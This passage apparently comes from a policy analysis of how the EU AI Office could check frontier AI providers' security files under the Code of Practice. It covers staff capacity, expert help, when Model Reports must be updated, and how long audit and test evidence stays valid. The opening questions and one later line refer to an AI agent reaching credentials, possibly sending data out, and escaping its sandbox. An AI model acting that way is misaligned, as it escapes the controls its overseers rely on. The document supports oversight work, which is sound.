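- Which passwords and keys did the agent reach, and could any of them open that storage?
- Would the limit on outgoing data have applied to the route it used?
- Who noticed first, and how long did it take?

The answers would serve her better than a general description of the sandbox. None of them requires a server name.

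### Whether the AI Office can do this work

The public staff figures don't include the number of network security specialists, which is the figure that matters most here. Agence Europe counted 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety. McNeil reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and it is unclear whether Agence Europe's count includes these 38. In 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole.

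A rough estimate suggests that the Office could manage the desk work. If 15 providers each send two Model Reports a year, and the security part of each takes four person-weeks to assess, the total is 120 person-weeks. If the Office also spends 25 person-weeks on each of four incidents, the total rises to 220 person-weeks, or about five specialists working 44 weeks a year. Hiring five such specialists would be hard but realistic. Following a red-team exercise at every provider or regularly visiting data centres would take far more staff time.

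The Office's scientific advisers can help with part of this. Its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is an Oxford computer scientist known for work on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. That expertise is more relevant to whether a model can escape its sandbox than to who can log into a storage server. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, but we cannot tell from its size how many members have tested a data centre's defences or could spend a month on this work.

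No public arrangement seems to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a role in reviewing providers' security files, though it is the obvious body to help. Informal contact proved limited in 2026, before the enforcement powers began. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA about the cyber risks of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EU had sought access to the model for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share it, TNW reported. If ENISA did join a review, more people would read the file, so it would be better to borrow two of its specialists than to send the agency a copy.

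Others want the EU to check more for itself. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter, three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify them. Martino Lena noted that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Placing two people at each of 15 providers would take 30 staff, nearly all of the summer's expansion.

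For now, the Office can probably judge whether a written case is coherent and spot what is missing, but it will depend mostly on auditors, testers and appointed experts to find out whether the documents are true. A provider that arranges for its auditor to speak freely to the Office therefore gives it information it would struggle to get elsewhere.

### When evidence expires

Measure 7.6 of the Code requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. An attempted theft that never led to an incident report could therefore still require an update. If the signatory triggers the requirement by deliberately changing the model, it must finish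 updating the report before it puts the change on the market. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report.

A signatory can skip the six-monthly update for one of its most capable models if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted one. None of these exceptions requires the provider's defences to have stayed the same. A provider could move Model Z's weights to a new data centre, replace its storage software and lose half its security team, and still not have to send a six-monthly update, because the model itself hadn't changed.

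The official can close most of this gap by asking the signatory to add security events to its list of conditions under which its justification would fail. These could include a new site for the weights, a new way to access them or the loss of a control that the argument depends on. Under Measure 7.6, the occurrence of any listed condition is a ground for an update.

The Code sets no expiry date for individual pieces of evidence. These are reasonable rules of thumb:

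| Evidence | When to stop relying on it |
| --- | --- |
| Type II audit report | For anything after its period, or for systems added since |
| Penetration test | When engineers substantially change the tested software |
| Red-team exercise | After a year, or sooner if the network or the security team changes |
| Retest of a repair | When a new version could bring the flaw back |
| Reasons for the Security Goal | When the provider has a more capable model, or attackers gain better tools |

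Evidence can also expire even if nothing changes at the company. A test from January shows how well the defences withstood the tools that testers had in January. The official should therefore record the date of each test and which AI tools the testers used. If attackers have much better tools by the autumn, she can ask for a new test.
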